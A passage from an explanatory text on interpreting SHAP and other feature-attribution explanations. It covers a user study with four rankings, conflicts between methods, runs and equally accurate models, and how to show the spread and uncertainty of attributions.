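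Seven of the ten agreed to join the main study, which also took place that summer. Each spoke with an interviewer by video call for about an hour and worked through two Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and charts. Three who regularly worked with medical data received the health model, and the other four received the census model.

| Content | First notebook | Second notebook |
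|---|---|---|
| The model and a description of its data | Yes | Yes |
| Beeswarm plot of all features' attributions | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence plot for each feature | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking by mean absolute attribution, with suggested uses | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings by range, typical range and frequency in the top three, with suggested uses | No | Yes |

Participants thought aloud as they explored each notebook. After each one, the interviewer asked what they thought the model had learned overall, how they would explain this to a non-developer, and what they would do next to debug the model. At the end, participants gave their opinions of the rankings and said whether they would use several in their own work.

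All participants saw the notebook with one ranking before the notebook with four, so that Okeson and colleagues could first observe how people used the standard ranking and then see what changed. Reversing the order for half the participants, as is usual, wouldn't have worked well because people who had already seen four rankings couldn't have reacted to the standard one as developers ordinarily do. But the fixed order makes it harder to say what caused any change.

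### What the developers did with four rankings

With the first notebook, most participants described the model in terms of the few features at the top of the standard ranking, and usually explored only three to five features. With the second, they compared the rankings.

Three of the seven participants looked for features that ranked highly in several lists, and they became more confident that those features were influential. One of them had named age as important after seeing the first notebook. Finding age near the top of the other rankings made this developer more confident in the claim and more willing to present it to colleagues. Two participants independently described trying to "flatten" the four rankings back into a single list.

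Their added certainty was partly reasonable. If age ranks highly in all four summaries, the claim that age is important holds under several meanings of "important". But all four rankings use the same attributions, so they are not independent evidence. If SHAP gives age too much credit, age will probably rank too high in all of them.

Five of the seven looked for disagreements instead, or as well, and used them to learn something new about the model or to start debugging. One developer, working with the census model, had listed capital gain as influential because it was third in the standard ranking. In the second notebook, they noticed that capital gain and capital loss changed places between rankings, and suggested that a few extreme values had pulled up the mean for capital gain. This suggestion was useful but perhaps incomplete, since capital gain is in the top three for a fifth of people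 and so affects more than a few outliers.

Another participant, a developer working with the health model, saw the large range for blood cell counts and wanted to check that the values were realistic. The ranking by frequency in the top three prompted the same developer to look more closely at diastolic blood pressure. This led to a plot showing a group of patients with readings below 20, which is hardly plausible for a living person, so the values were probably missing or wrong.

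One participant proposed sorting features into those that always ranked high, those that always ranked low, and those whose rank changed, then investigating only the last group. This would save time, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' ring shows that a feature with a consistently low rank is not always safe to ignore.

The second notebook also made participants doubt the simple answers they had given earlier. One said it had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each feature was. Another said there were now four plots that seemed roughly equivalent, and it was no longer clear which to trust or use to answer the question.

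These remarks express different kinds of doubt. The participant with broader confidence intervals was less sure how much each feature mattered. The one who couldn't choose between the plots may have been unsure what "important" meant in the question. That uncertainty could be healthy, since the question was ambiguous, but an interviewer could also have removed it by asking a more precise question. Okeson and colleagues count both doubts as uncertainty about the model. They don't report how many participants became less certain, or by how much, because they drew the finding from what people said and did not ask for ratings.

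Participants became more certain about features on which the rankings agreed, such as age, but more tentative in their overall view of the model. A single question about confidence in the model would not have revealed this difference.

### Why the beeswarm plot had not been enough

A beeswarm plot shows the range of a feature's attributions as the distance between the outermost dots in its row. Participants had this plot in the first notebook, along with a dependence plot for every feature. One participant said that the new charts contained similar information to the beeswarm plot but were "much easier to read". From this, Okeson and colleagues concluded that the earlier plots had not made the distribution salient enough to curb participants' overconfidence.

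Salience is how strongly one part of a display draws attention compared with the rest. If Okeson and colleagues are right, people can keep a mistaken belief even when a tool contains the information that would correct it, because they pay more attention to something simpler beside it. Adding detail to an explanation would then not be enough, and designers would also have to decide what people will notice first.

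The result is also a disappointing one for the beeswarm plot. Lundberg and colleagues had presented it in 2019 as a way to avoid merging the size of an effect and how common it is into one number, so that rare, large effects would be visible. (Lundberg was also one of Okeson's co-authors.)

The plot's default row order supports the idea that salience was the problem. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, the plot sorts its rows by mean absolute attribution by default, which gives less emphasis to rare, large effects. If the notebooks used this default, the first thing a reader would see in the beeswarm plot was the same order as in the bar chart beside it, with capital loss eighth in both. Users can instead sort the rows by each feature's largest absolute attribution, which would move features like B to the top without a new chart.

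However, the study can't establish that salience was the cause, because the second notebook differed from the first in several ways. The new rankings were more prominent than the tails of a beeswarm plot, but they also spared participants a good deal of work. The census data in SHAP's documentation cover 32,561 people, so the typical range leaves out more than 1,600 dots at each end of every row, too many to count by eye. A developer might have noticed the long tail for capital loss but been unable to compare it with the tails of ten other features. Drawing more attention to the plot would not have helped that developer much, because the difficulty was in reading it.

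The participant who found the new charts easier to read may have meant this. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also criticises the plot as hard to interpret, though it argues the point without an experiment on readers. A beeswarm plot flattens each feature's curve into a row. It often shows the feature's value in the same red and blue that other SHAP charts use for positive and negative attributions, so a reader can confuse a feature's value with its effect. *InstaSHAP* recommends looking at the original curves. For readers who don't want to look at every curve, it suggests removing the colour or replacing the plot with a single measure of spread, such as the variance, which would be similar to Okeson and colleagues' rankings.

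One of the new rankings also contained information that the beeswarm plot lacked. The plot has a dot for every person in every row, but nothing connects each person's dots across rows, so readers can't tell which features were in anyone's top three. Suppose feature C has an attribution of 3 in half of the cases and 1 in the rest, and feature D has an attribution of 2 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest. C has the larger attribution in every case if their higher values occur in the same cases, but D has the larger one in half of the cases if their higher values occur in opposite cases. The beeswarm plot looks identical in both situations. The participants may therefore have changed their minds about capital gain partly because they learned that it was in the top three for only 20% of people.

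The written guidance may also have influenced participants. Each ranking came with a short list of potential uses, which said that the range could help find extreme outliers and the typical range could help find subsets of the data. Participants mostly followed this advice, so when one of them used the range to look for outliers, the list may have influenced them as much as the chart did. Okeson and colleagues don't mention a similar list for the beeswarm plot. A sentence above that plot telling readers to look for long tails might have had some of the same effect.

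All participants also looked at the same model and answered the same three questions a second time. People often find new problems on a second look, and being asked a question twice can suggest that the first answer was incomplete. The interviewer was present throughout, and the researchers write that they had hoped the additional rankings would make developers less confident in the standard one. Participants may have sensed that hope. The first author coded all the transcripts, though the whole team took part in the later analysis.

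Another possible explanation is that participants didn't understand the charts well, since Kaur and colleagues had found that few data scientists could accurately describe what SHAP's charts showed. Okeson and colleagues' participants were experienced users, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. One group of developers would see the first notebook twice, to measure the effect of a second look alone. Another would see the same beeswarm plot with the unusual dots highlighted but no new rankings, as in other experiments that vary only a display's emphasis. A third would see the four rankings without any suggested uses. If highlighting alone made developers as cautious as the new rankings did, we would have much better evidence that salience was the cause.

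The word "overconfidence" is also an inference, because this study did not measure calibration or score participants' descriptions of the model against known answers. Many of the first answers were presumably true, since the features at the top of the standard ranking have the largest attributions on average. Those answers were incomplete, and anyone who took them to mean that capital gain mattered for most people was wrong. But age was important to the census model, so a developer who became less sure of that would have become less accurate.

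The best-supported finding is that the four rankings changed what these seven people did. They examined features they had passed over, and at least one of them found a probable error in the data. This finding holds whether or not salience was the reason, and however sure the participants felt.

### The time it takes

The participants' most common worry was that comparing rankings would take too long. One said that people in industry are often short of time and might not explore the other rankings, though this participant also felt that they ought to be more careful in future. Developers use a single ranking because it is quick, and they can't realistically study a plot of every feature in a model with hundreds or thousands of them.

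Okeson and colleagues think that the participants may have been too pessimistic, since they were seeing the rankings for the first time and used them for less than an hour. Practice might make the comparison faster. But the participants had nothing to do except answer an interviewer's questions, so they may have looked at the charts more carefully than they would at work. The researchers also note that they tested only two datasets, and that the results might differ for data with far more features, where the four rankings would be longer and could take much more effort to compare.

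A later experiment gives reason to take the worry seriously. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) assigned 119 people with experience of machine learning to five groups and asked them to explore a dataset and answer questions about the data and a model. The control group had no explanation tools, two groups had static charts from SHAP or a generalised additive model, and two had interactive tools. People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People with interactive tools found them harder work and less usable, and still gave inaccurate answers.

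The researchers explain this by "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. People can find a plausible answer quickly in a chart, so they stop looking sooner. Developers with four rankings might also satisfice by choosing the one they like best, much as some interviewees in the credit-card study kept to a favourite explanation when shown three.

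In exploratory analyses of the same experiment, lower confidence and greater scepticism tended to go with more accurate answers, which offers some support for the idea that doubt can be useful. This correlation doesn't show that making developers less confident would make them more accurate. The experiment also compared explanation tools with no tools, not one ranking with several.

Developers could keep some of the benefit with less work by checking only the features that change places. Five of Okeson and colleagues' seven participants already used disagreements between rankings to find something worth investigating. Software could compare the rankings and list the features whose ranks differ most, such as capital loss, which moves from eighth place to second. A developer would then have a few plots to open instead of four rankings to read, although she would still have to work out why the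 ranks differed.

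## Explanations from different methods, runs and models

Readers can learn from several rankings of the same attributions that "important" has more than one meaning, but not whether another calculation would give the same attributions. A developer can get conflicting attributions by applying another method to the same model, by running the same method again, or by explaining another model that predicts equally well. The charts may look much the same in all three cases, but the conflict has a different cause in each, and readers should draw different conclusions from it.

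### Different methods, one model

One alternative to SHAP and LIME is the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes when one feature increases and the others stay fixed. A related method, Gradient × Input, multiplies this rate by the feature's value. We can work out every number by hand for the simple loan formula and its applicant, who earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and has held her job for 8 years.

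| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +15 | −5 |
| Debt | −1 | −20 | −8 |
| Years in current job | +1 | +8 | +3 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of another $1,000 or another year. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while Gradient × Input in effect compares her with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in a job. Her income therefore counts in her favour under Gradient × Input and against her under SHAP.

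For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what they regard as a conflict between explanations. Twenty-two said that they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To judge whether explanations conflicted, they looked mainly at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Twenty-four thought that the numbers different methods give to features were not comparable.

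Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$A_k(E_a,E_b)=\frac{\bigl|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)\,\bigr|}{k}.$$

$E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two explanations, and $\mathrm{top}_k$ gives the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs. With $k=2$, the gradient's top features are debt and years in the job, while SHAP's are debt and income, so they share one of two and their agreement is 0.5. Gradient × Input and SHAP have an agreement of 1 because their top two features are the same, and these are also in the same order. Sign agreement, a stricter measure, counts a shared feature only if its sign also matches. It is 0.5 for this second pair because the signs for income differ.

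Overlap scores need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random orders of $d$ features share $k/d$ of their top $k$ on average, and when $k$ is close to $d$ even opposite orders must overlap. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one dataset, of criminal defendants, that has only seven. Feature agreement there couldn't fall below 0.6 and would average 0.71 by chance, so a score of 0.7 would not be a sign of agreement.

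They applied six methods to models of tabular data, news text and images. They drew enough samples for the results of the sampling-based methods to settle, so most of the disagreement should come from the methods themselves. The gradient nearly always agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points near the case, and Gradient × Input nearly always agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a starting point to the case. For a weighted sum like the loan formula, the first pair give identical results, and so do the second pair if the path starts at zero. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

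With news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed far better on images when both treated whole regions of the picture as features, sharing 95% of their top features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features and the complexity of the model. They acknowledge that the number of features matters partly because a longer list can be ordered in more ways.

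These conflicts are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. One interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and concluded that the prediction was believable only under the first. But two methods give income opposite signs in the loan formula even though nothing is wrong with the prediction. The developer needs to know what each method compares the case with before treating a conflict as a warning.

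### Repeated runs of one method

The commonly used version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values from a background sample of cases in the data. A different sample slightly changes the comparison. Suppose the lender's software draws 100 past applicants who earn $40,000 and owe $12,000 on average. Our applicant's attributions are then −5 for income and −8 for debt. If the next 100 earn $44,000 and owe $14,000 on average, her attributions become −7 and −6. Income has replaced debt as the main reason for her low score, although her details and the model are the same.

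In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens. They explained each prediction five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 cases, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. In one example from a German credit dataset, a neural network gave an applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

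| Feature | Attribution over five runs | Rank over five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Current account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Across all applicants, two runs on the same neural network gave a different top three in 28% of comparisons. The figure was 30% for a diabetes dataset, 24% for a census income dataset, and 49% for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, few of whom default. The most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons in the Give Me Some Credit data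 and in 4% in the German data.

The attributions often changed much less than the rankings. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between two sets of attributions, almost no pair of runs exceeded their benchmark for random variation, though the benchmark depends on assumptions that they chose. If two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.049, a tiny change reverses their order. A list that shows only the order makes this look like a real change in how the model assessed the applicant. Some of the disagreement that readers see therefore comes from the ranking format, and a chart that included the numbers would look more stable.

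Explanations vary less when they are computed with more background cases. In the Give Me Some Credit data, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. The differences practically disappeared when the researchers used all the training cases in the much smaller diabetes dataset. But even with 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. For models built from decision trees, developers can avoid the sampling by using the exact method.

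As a shortcut, a developer can replace the background sample with a small set of typical cases, which the software finds by grouping similar ones. The results then barely change between runs, but they can differ consistently from those the full data would give. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, 89% of the explanations made this way had different top three features from an explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% of those made with ordinary random samples. So a developer who gets the same result on a rerun can infer that the calculation is stable, but not that the result matches what the full data would give.

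Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with new random seeds, which set the starting point of training. On the two smaller datasets, retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on the two larger ones rerunning SHAP changed them more. For a developer with only a few hundred records, variation between retrained models is therefore a greater concern than variation between SHAP runs.

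### Equally accurate models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, put two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the same set if

$$\delta_i(h_1,h_2)\le\epsilon_i \quad\text{for every performance measure } i,$$

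where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the models on measure $i$, such as accuracy, and $\epsilon_i$ is the largest difference that the developer is willing to ignore. Which member of the set a company ends up using can depend on deliberate decisions, on habit, or on something as arbitrary as a random seed. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which models from the same set produced conflicting attributions.

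Such conflicts arise easily when features carry overlapping information. If a lender records both yearly and monthly income, one model can use the yearly figure and ignore the monthly one, while another does the reverse. Their predictions will be nearly identical, but the version of SHAP that gives unused features zero will assign monthly income no importance in the first model and a great deal in the second. Both results are accurate, but they describe different models, so a better explanation method would not resolve the conflict.

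The clearest current measurements come from genetics, where researchers often publish the list of important features as their result. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 models to tell tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. All were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. The models differed in how the patients were divided between training and testing (100 ways) and in the strength of a penalty on large weights (100 settings for each division). Developers normally choose the penalty by testing a range of values and keeping the one that predicts best.

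Models with a strong penalty were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with a weak one, and average accuracy was about 98.4%, so accuracy gave little reason to choose between them. But different genes ranked highest in the two groups. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions of the data, and for the weakly penalised models in none. Sampling noise can't explain the pattern, because SHAP, which involves no random sampling for models of this kind, showed the same dependence on the penalty as LIME.

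### What an average of explanations describes

Researchers often respond to conflicting explanations by averaging them. This works well when the conflict is sampling noise around one correct value, as it is between runs of SHAP on a fixed model. It is riskier when the explanations come from different models. Suppose two models predict equally well and have these importance scores:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
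|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Monthly income | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Debt | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The average puts yearly and monthly income at the top. A reader would conclude that the lender counts income twice, but neither model does. Each number in the last column is a correct average for the two models, but taken together the numbers don't describe either one. If the lender built a new model by averaging the two models' predictions, its SHAP attributions for each applicant would be the averages of theirs, and it would use both income figures. But the lender would then have to test and use that combined model, and people who average explanations don't usually do that.

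Bensmail simulated the usual practice with 50 imaginary researchers. Each divided the data in ten ways, tried ten penalty strengths on each division, averaged the 100 resulting explanations and reported the top 50 genes. On average, the closest single model had 41 of the reported genes in its own top 50, and no model had all 50. For 43 of the researchers, the list combined genes typical of strong penalties with genes typical of weak ones more fully than any model they had trained. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the lists because few of the averaged models had a strong enough penalty to rank it highly.

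The range of penalties determined what the researchers found. Bensmail had each researcher average the same data twice, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with a range centred on weak ones. The two sets of models differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Once 25 genes that both kinds of model ranked highly were excluded, the two lists of ten genes to investigate further shared an average of only 2.4.

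Keeping only the genes that recur in most models has a different drawback. It leaves out the features on which models differ, which may be the ones a researcher most needs to know about. When a gene had to be in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models, the LIME lists shrank to 24 genes, all of which appeared together in at least one real model. But the lists then contained none of the 11 genes that were distinctive of the strongest penalties.

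Bensmail also rebuilt a published workflow for finding genetic markers and refitted its model to 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged list of 50 genes shared 23 with the closest refitted model, and none of its genes was in the top 50 of all 20 models. This is more troubling than the result of the penalty experiment, where the averaged list was at least close to some real model.

The simulated researchers all averaged signed attributions, so the attributions of a gene that raised the prediction in some models and lowered it in others could cancel out. Many real studies average absolute values instead, which Bensmail did not test. The table of two models shows that the warning about combinations still applies to those studies, but the numbers might be different.

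### How practitioners choose between explanations

Besides their interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study of what people do when two explanations conflict. The 25 participants were 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction, that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, and each showed the attributions of all seven features under a different method. The researchers told participants to assume the prediction was correct.

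Participants first judged how far the two charts agreed.

| Judgement | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% |
| Mostly agree | 28% |
| Mostly disagree | 50% |
| Completely disagree | 18% |

These shares probably understate the disagreement people would see in ordinary use. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant in the dataset whose two rankings matched best, yet in 68% of responses participants still judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed.

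Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on or answered "it depends". They gave the latter answer in 38% of cases, for example because they wanted more information or would ask an expert. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and Gradient × Input in only 7%.

Participants' reasons fell into three main groups. In 33% of the explanations they gave, they preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer, often without mentioning the charts. In 32%, they chose the chart that matched their intuition. In 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data.

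Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because an explanation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected. For example, the classifier that identified messages about atheism relied on the word "Posting". A developer who saw one chart that featured "Posting" and another full of religious words would find the second more plausible, choose it and miss the fault.

The other reasons are easier to defend, because a method's assumptions matter and somebody who always uses SHAP for tables at least can't switch to whichever chart looks best in a given case. Since the study had no known right answers, it can't show that participants chose badly. It also didn't measure how sure they were of their choices, so it can't show whether seeing a conflict made them less certain about which of the defendant's features the model relied on.

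Krishna and colleagues write that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from a later question about participants' own work and covers only the 14 people who had met such disagreements there. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation, five had no solution, and two checked which explanation matched the model's behaviour more closely. These answers show that the problem is real, but 86% is a rough estimate because the sample is so small.

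### What an opposing explanation does

Disagreement between explanations may be more useful when the predictions also differ. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, call an explanation "dissenting" if it comes from a second model that makes the opposite prediction. They compare this to hearing both sides in court, because a judge who hears only one side may be too easily persuaded.

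In their experiment, 178 people read 20 hotel reviews and decided which were genuine and which were fakes by writers who had never stayed at the hotels. All participants saw the same predictions from one model, which was wrong about eight reviews. The explanations, made with LIME, highlighted words in the review. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 45.

| Group | What participants saw with each review |
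|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's prediction |
| One-sided explanation | The prediction and the words that supported it |
| Dissenting explanation | The same, plus a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words |
| Two-sided explanation | The prediction, plus words for and against it from the same model |

Reingold and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person followed. People who saw dissenting explanations overrelied significantly less than those who saw one-sided ones. They also overrelied less than people who saw words for and against from a single model, so the effect wasn't simply due to having more to read or seeing evidence on both sides. They reported the least trust in the model's suggestions as well.

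Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If $a$ is the share of the 12 correct predictions that a person follows and $o$ is the share of the eight wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{12a+8(1-o)}{20}.$$

Suppose a dissenting explanation leads someone to reject two more of the model's wrong predictions. If her accuracy stays the same, she must also have rejected two more of the correct ones. Reingold and colleagues rightly point out that accuracy would have dropped if people had only become more suspicious of correct predictions. But unless accuracy improved by too little for the study to detect, the fall in overreliance came with a similar rise in rejections of correct predictions. Participants followed the model less often without becoming noticeably better at telling when it was wrong.

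A later comparison fits this reading. Another 45 people judged the same reviews with no help and got 61% right, about the same as the groups with help. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.12, compared with 0.34 for people given one-sided explanations. The dissenting group's agreement was close to that of the people without help. The second model seems to have largely cancelled the influence of the first.

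The experiment can't show that the highlighted words caused this. Participants in the dissenting group also learned that another model had reached the opposite conclusion, which is itself a good reason to hesitate. A group that saw the opposing prediction without any highlighted words would have separated the two effects. The one-sided explanations also didn't increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone, contrary to what the researchers expected, so the problem they set out to correct didn't appear in this task.

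The experiment also used an unusual set of reviews, those on which the two models disagreed. The first model was right on 87% of reviews in general, but on only 60% of these. That was no better than people did themselves, so they could lose little by ignoring the model, but ignoring a much more accurate one could lead them to more wrong answers.

### Evidence of doubt, or a choice of explanations

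A conflict between explanations can be useful evidence, but what it is evidence of depends on where it came from.

| What changed | What the conflict suggests | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The methods may be answering different questions | Choose the comparison that fits the question |
| The run | The attributions are too noisy to support the ranking | Use more samples or an exact method |
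| The model | The data allow several equally good ways to predict | Explain the model in use, and report that others rank features differently |

Someone who sees two conflicting charts without knowing their origin can't tell whether they come from different methods, runs or models. It is reasonable to become less certain in all three cases, but about different claims. If two runs disagree, the developer should be less sure that debt matters most to this model. If two equally accurate models disagree, she can remain sure of what her own model does and should doubt only that debt is needed to predict repayment.

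A conflict is also weaker evidence when someone can produce it at will. Reingold and colleagues wanted dissenting explanations for any review, so they took a trained neural network and trained it further on that review alone until its prediction changed. This worked for about 80% of reviews, and the altered models were still about 88% accurate overall. When two models trained in the ordinary way disagree, their disagreement shows that the case is harder than most. A disagreement that researchers can create for most reviews gives much less information about which predictions are wrong, though it may still encourage people to think for themselves.

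The evidence that people pick the explanation they prefer comes mainly from their own accounts. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study gave familiarity and intuition as reasons for their choices. But they answered "it depends" more than a third of the time, so conflicting explanations did make some people hold back from choosing. Both responses are likely whenever a tool shows several explanations and leaves the reader to reconcile them.

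A lender could rerun SHAP until a feature it would rather not discuss dropped out of the top three, and every run would be a legitimate output of the method. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature reached the top three over several runs instead of publishing a single run. If the lender also fixes the method and the number of runs before looking at any results, it cannot select a favourable one.

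## Showing the spread and uncertainty of attributions

A lender who reports how often debt ranked among the top three features across several runs helps readers judge how much to trust the ranking. A chart can do something similar for each attribution by adding an interval or shape that shows which other values are plausible. But the same shaded band can represent different things, and readers who mistake one for another may start to doubt a well-supported claim or become more confident in a poorly supported one.

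### What a band can mean

In the larger loan model, bankruptcy has an attribution of −45 for one applicant in ten and +5 for the rest, with a mean absolute attribution of 9. The standard deviation of the absolute attributions, which is the usual measure of spread, is 12. If the lender calculates the mean from a random sample of $n$ applicants, the standard error shows how far it is likely to be from the mean for all applicants:

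$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error is 0.12, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 8.8 to 9.2. The lender knows the mean precisely, yet no applicant has an attribution of that size, because every one is either 5 or 45. A larger sample would narrow the interval further but leave the spread at 12.

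Neither number measures uncertainty about a single applicant. If a bankrupt applicant's record is correct and the software calculates exactly, her attribution of −45 is exact, but the model's prediction can still leave her outcome very uncertain.

| What the band shows | In the loan example | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across cases | Bankruptcy moves some scores by 5 points and others by 45 | Nothing, unless the model or the applicants change |
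| Uncertainty about one attribution | An applicant's debt attribution is −8, but she may not owe exactly $20,000 | A better record, or more samples in the calculation |
| Uncertainty about the prediction | A 60% chance of repayment means that she may well default | More informative features or a better model |

The interval from 8.8 to 9.2 shows none of these. It tells readers only how well the lender knows the average.

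Even experts can misread a display of spread. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that plots the average prediction against a feature's value, first for all cases and then for cases similar to the one of interest. An optional band shows the standard deviation around that average. Five machine-learning experts tried the tool, and one of them took the band for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. All five understood it in the end, but the researchers had guided them through the tool.

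Kleinau and colleagues describe the band as the uncertainty of the mean predictions, but it is a standard deviation across cases, which mostly shows how much the cases differ. With many similar cases, the uncertainty of the mean would be much smaller than the band.

### How noise in an input reaches an attribution

Attributions can be uncertain because the inputs are uncertain. A sensor may misread a temperature, or an applicant may only estimate her debts. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how this uncertainty affects the attribution. The software creates many versions of the case, each with a different random error added to the uncertain input, and calculates the attribution for each. It then plots all the results instead of a single value.

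Suppose our applicant's debt of $20,000 is an estimate with a standard deviation of $3,000. The draws might include debts of $17,000, $21,000 and $24,000, which have attributions of −5, −9 and −12 under the simple loan formula. Each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the attribution by one point, so we can calculate without sampling that the attributions have a standard deviation of 3 points.

Sampling is more useful when a feature's effect is not linear. Suppose another lender takes 16 points off anyone who owes more than $20,000, and a quarter of applicants do. The average loss is 4 points, so the attribution of debt is −12 above $20,000 and +4 at or below it. If an applicant's debt is estimated at $20,000, about half of the draws give −12 and half give +4.

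An error bar, here a line extending one standard deviation either side of the mean, would run from −12 to +4. Its centre would be −4, a value that never occurs. A violin plot, which is wider where more of the draws fall, would reveal this problem by showing two separate bulges.

The uncertainties of the attributions don't simply add up to the uncertainty of the prediction. If the errors in different readings are independent and the model adds up its features, the squares add up instead:

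$$u^2=\sum_i u_i^2 ,$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and $u_i$ is that of attribution $i$. If the applicant's income is uncertain by $8,000, its attribution is uncertain by 4 points. Together with the 3 points for debt, this makes her prediction uncertain by 5 points and not 7, because errors in separate readings often partly cancel. One of the people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed expected a simple sum and noticed that the numbers didn't match.

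### Intervals that are too narrow

Limited training data are another source of uncertainty, since a model trained on different records might have relied on different features. This matters a great deal to a scientist who uses a model to learn which features are important in the world, but little to a developer checking her own model.

For that purpose, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct uncertainty sets. An uncertainty set is a range that should contain the importance of a feature in the best possible model, even though nobody knows which model that is:

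$$\Pr\bigl[\phi(f^*)\in C\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $f^*$ is the unknown best model, $\phi$ is the feature's importance in that model, $C$ is the range, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the range misses this importance, for example 5%.

The obvious way to get a range for a feature's importance is to fit the model many times and see how much the importance varies. Marx and colleagues tested this method and three of their own on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 100 true models with three features, two of which were almost perfectly correlated, and drew 100 cases from each.

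| Method | Ranges containing the true importance | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fits | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The ranges from repeated fits were far too narrow to meet the 95% target. In one example, only one of the two correlated features mattered, and the fitted models consistently underestimated its importance. When models share an error, their estimates agree and so look precise even though they are wrong.

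The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which models are likely and explains many models drawn from those that remain plausible given the data. The conformal method also starts from such an assumption, but uses it to run simulations. Each simulation draws a model to treat as the truth, generates data from it, fits a new model to those data, and records how far the new model's importance scores are from those of the true model. The typical size of these errors sets the width of the range. The frequentist method needs no such assumption. It looks for the lowest and highest importance among all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, which gives a safe but very wide range.

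When Marx and colleagues gave the Bayesian method a wrong starting assumption about the average of the true models' weights, its ranges contained the truth only 75% of the time. Under the same conditions, the conformal method's ranges were slightly wider than before and contained the truth 99% of the time.

On real data, the conformal method supported some feature rankings but not others. In data on cars' fuel economy, engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance with little uncertainty. In data on wine, the importance ranges of different features overlapped, and Marx and colleagues advise caution about any conclusion drawn from such features.

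### Judging whether an order is reliable

Overlap between error bars is only a rough guide to how likely two features are to be in the wrong order. In the loan example, the attribution of income is −5 with a standard deviation of 4, and that of debt is −8 with a standard deviation of 3. Their error bars overlap heavily. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference of 3 points has a standard deviation of 5, and there is a 73% chance that debt lowered the applicant's score by more than income did.

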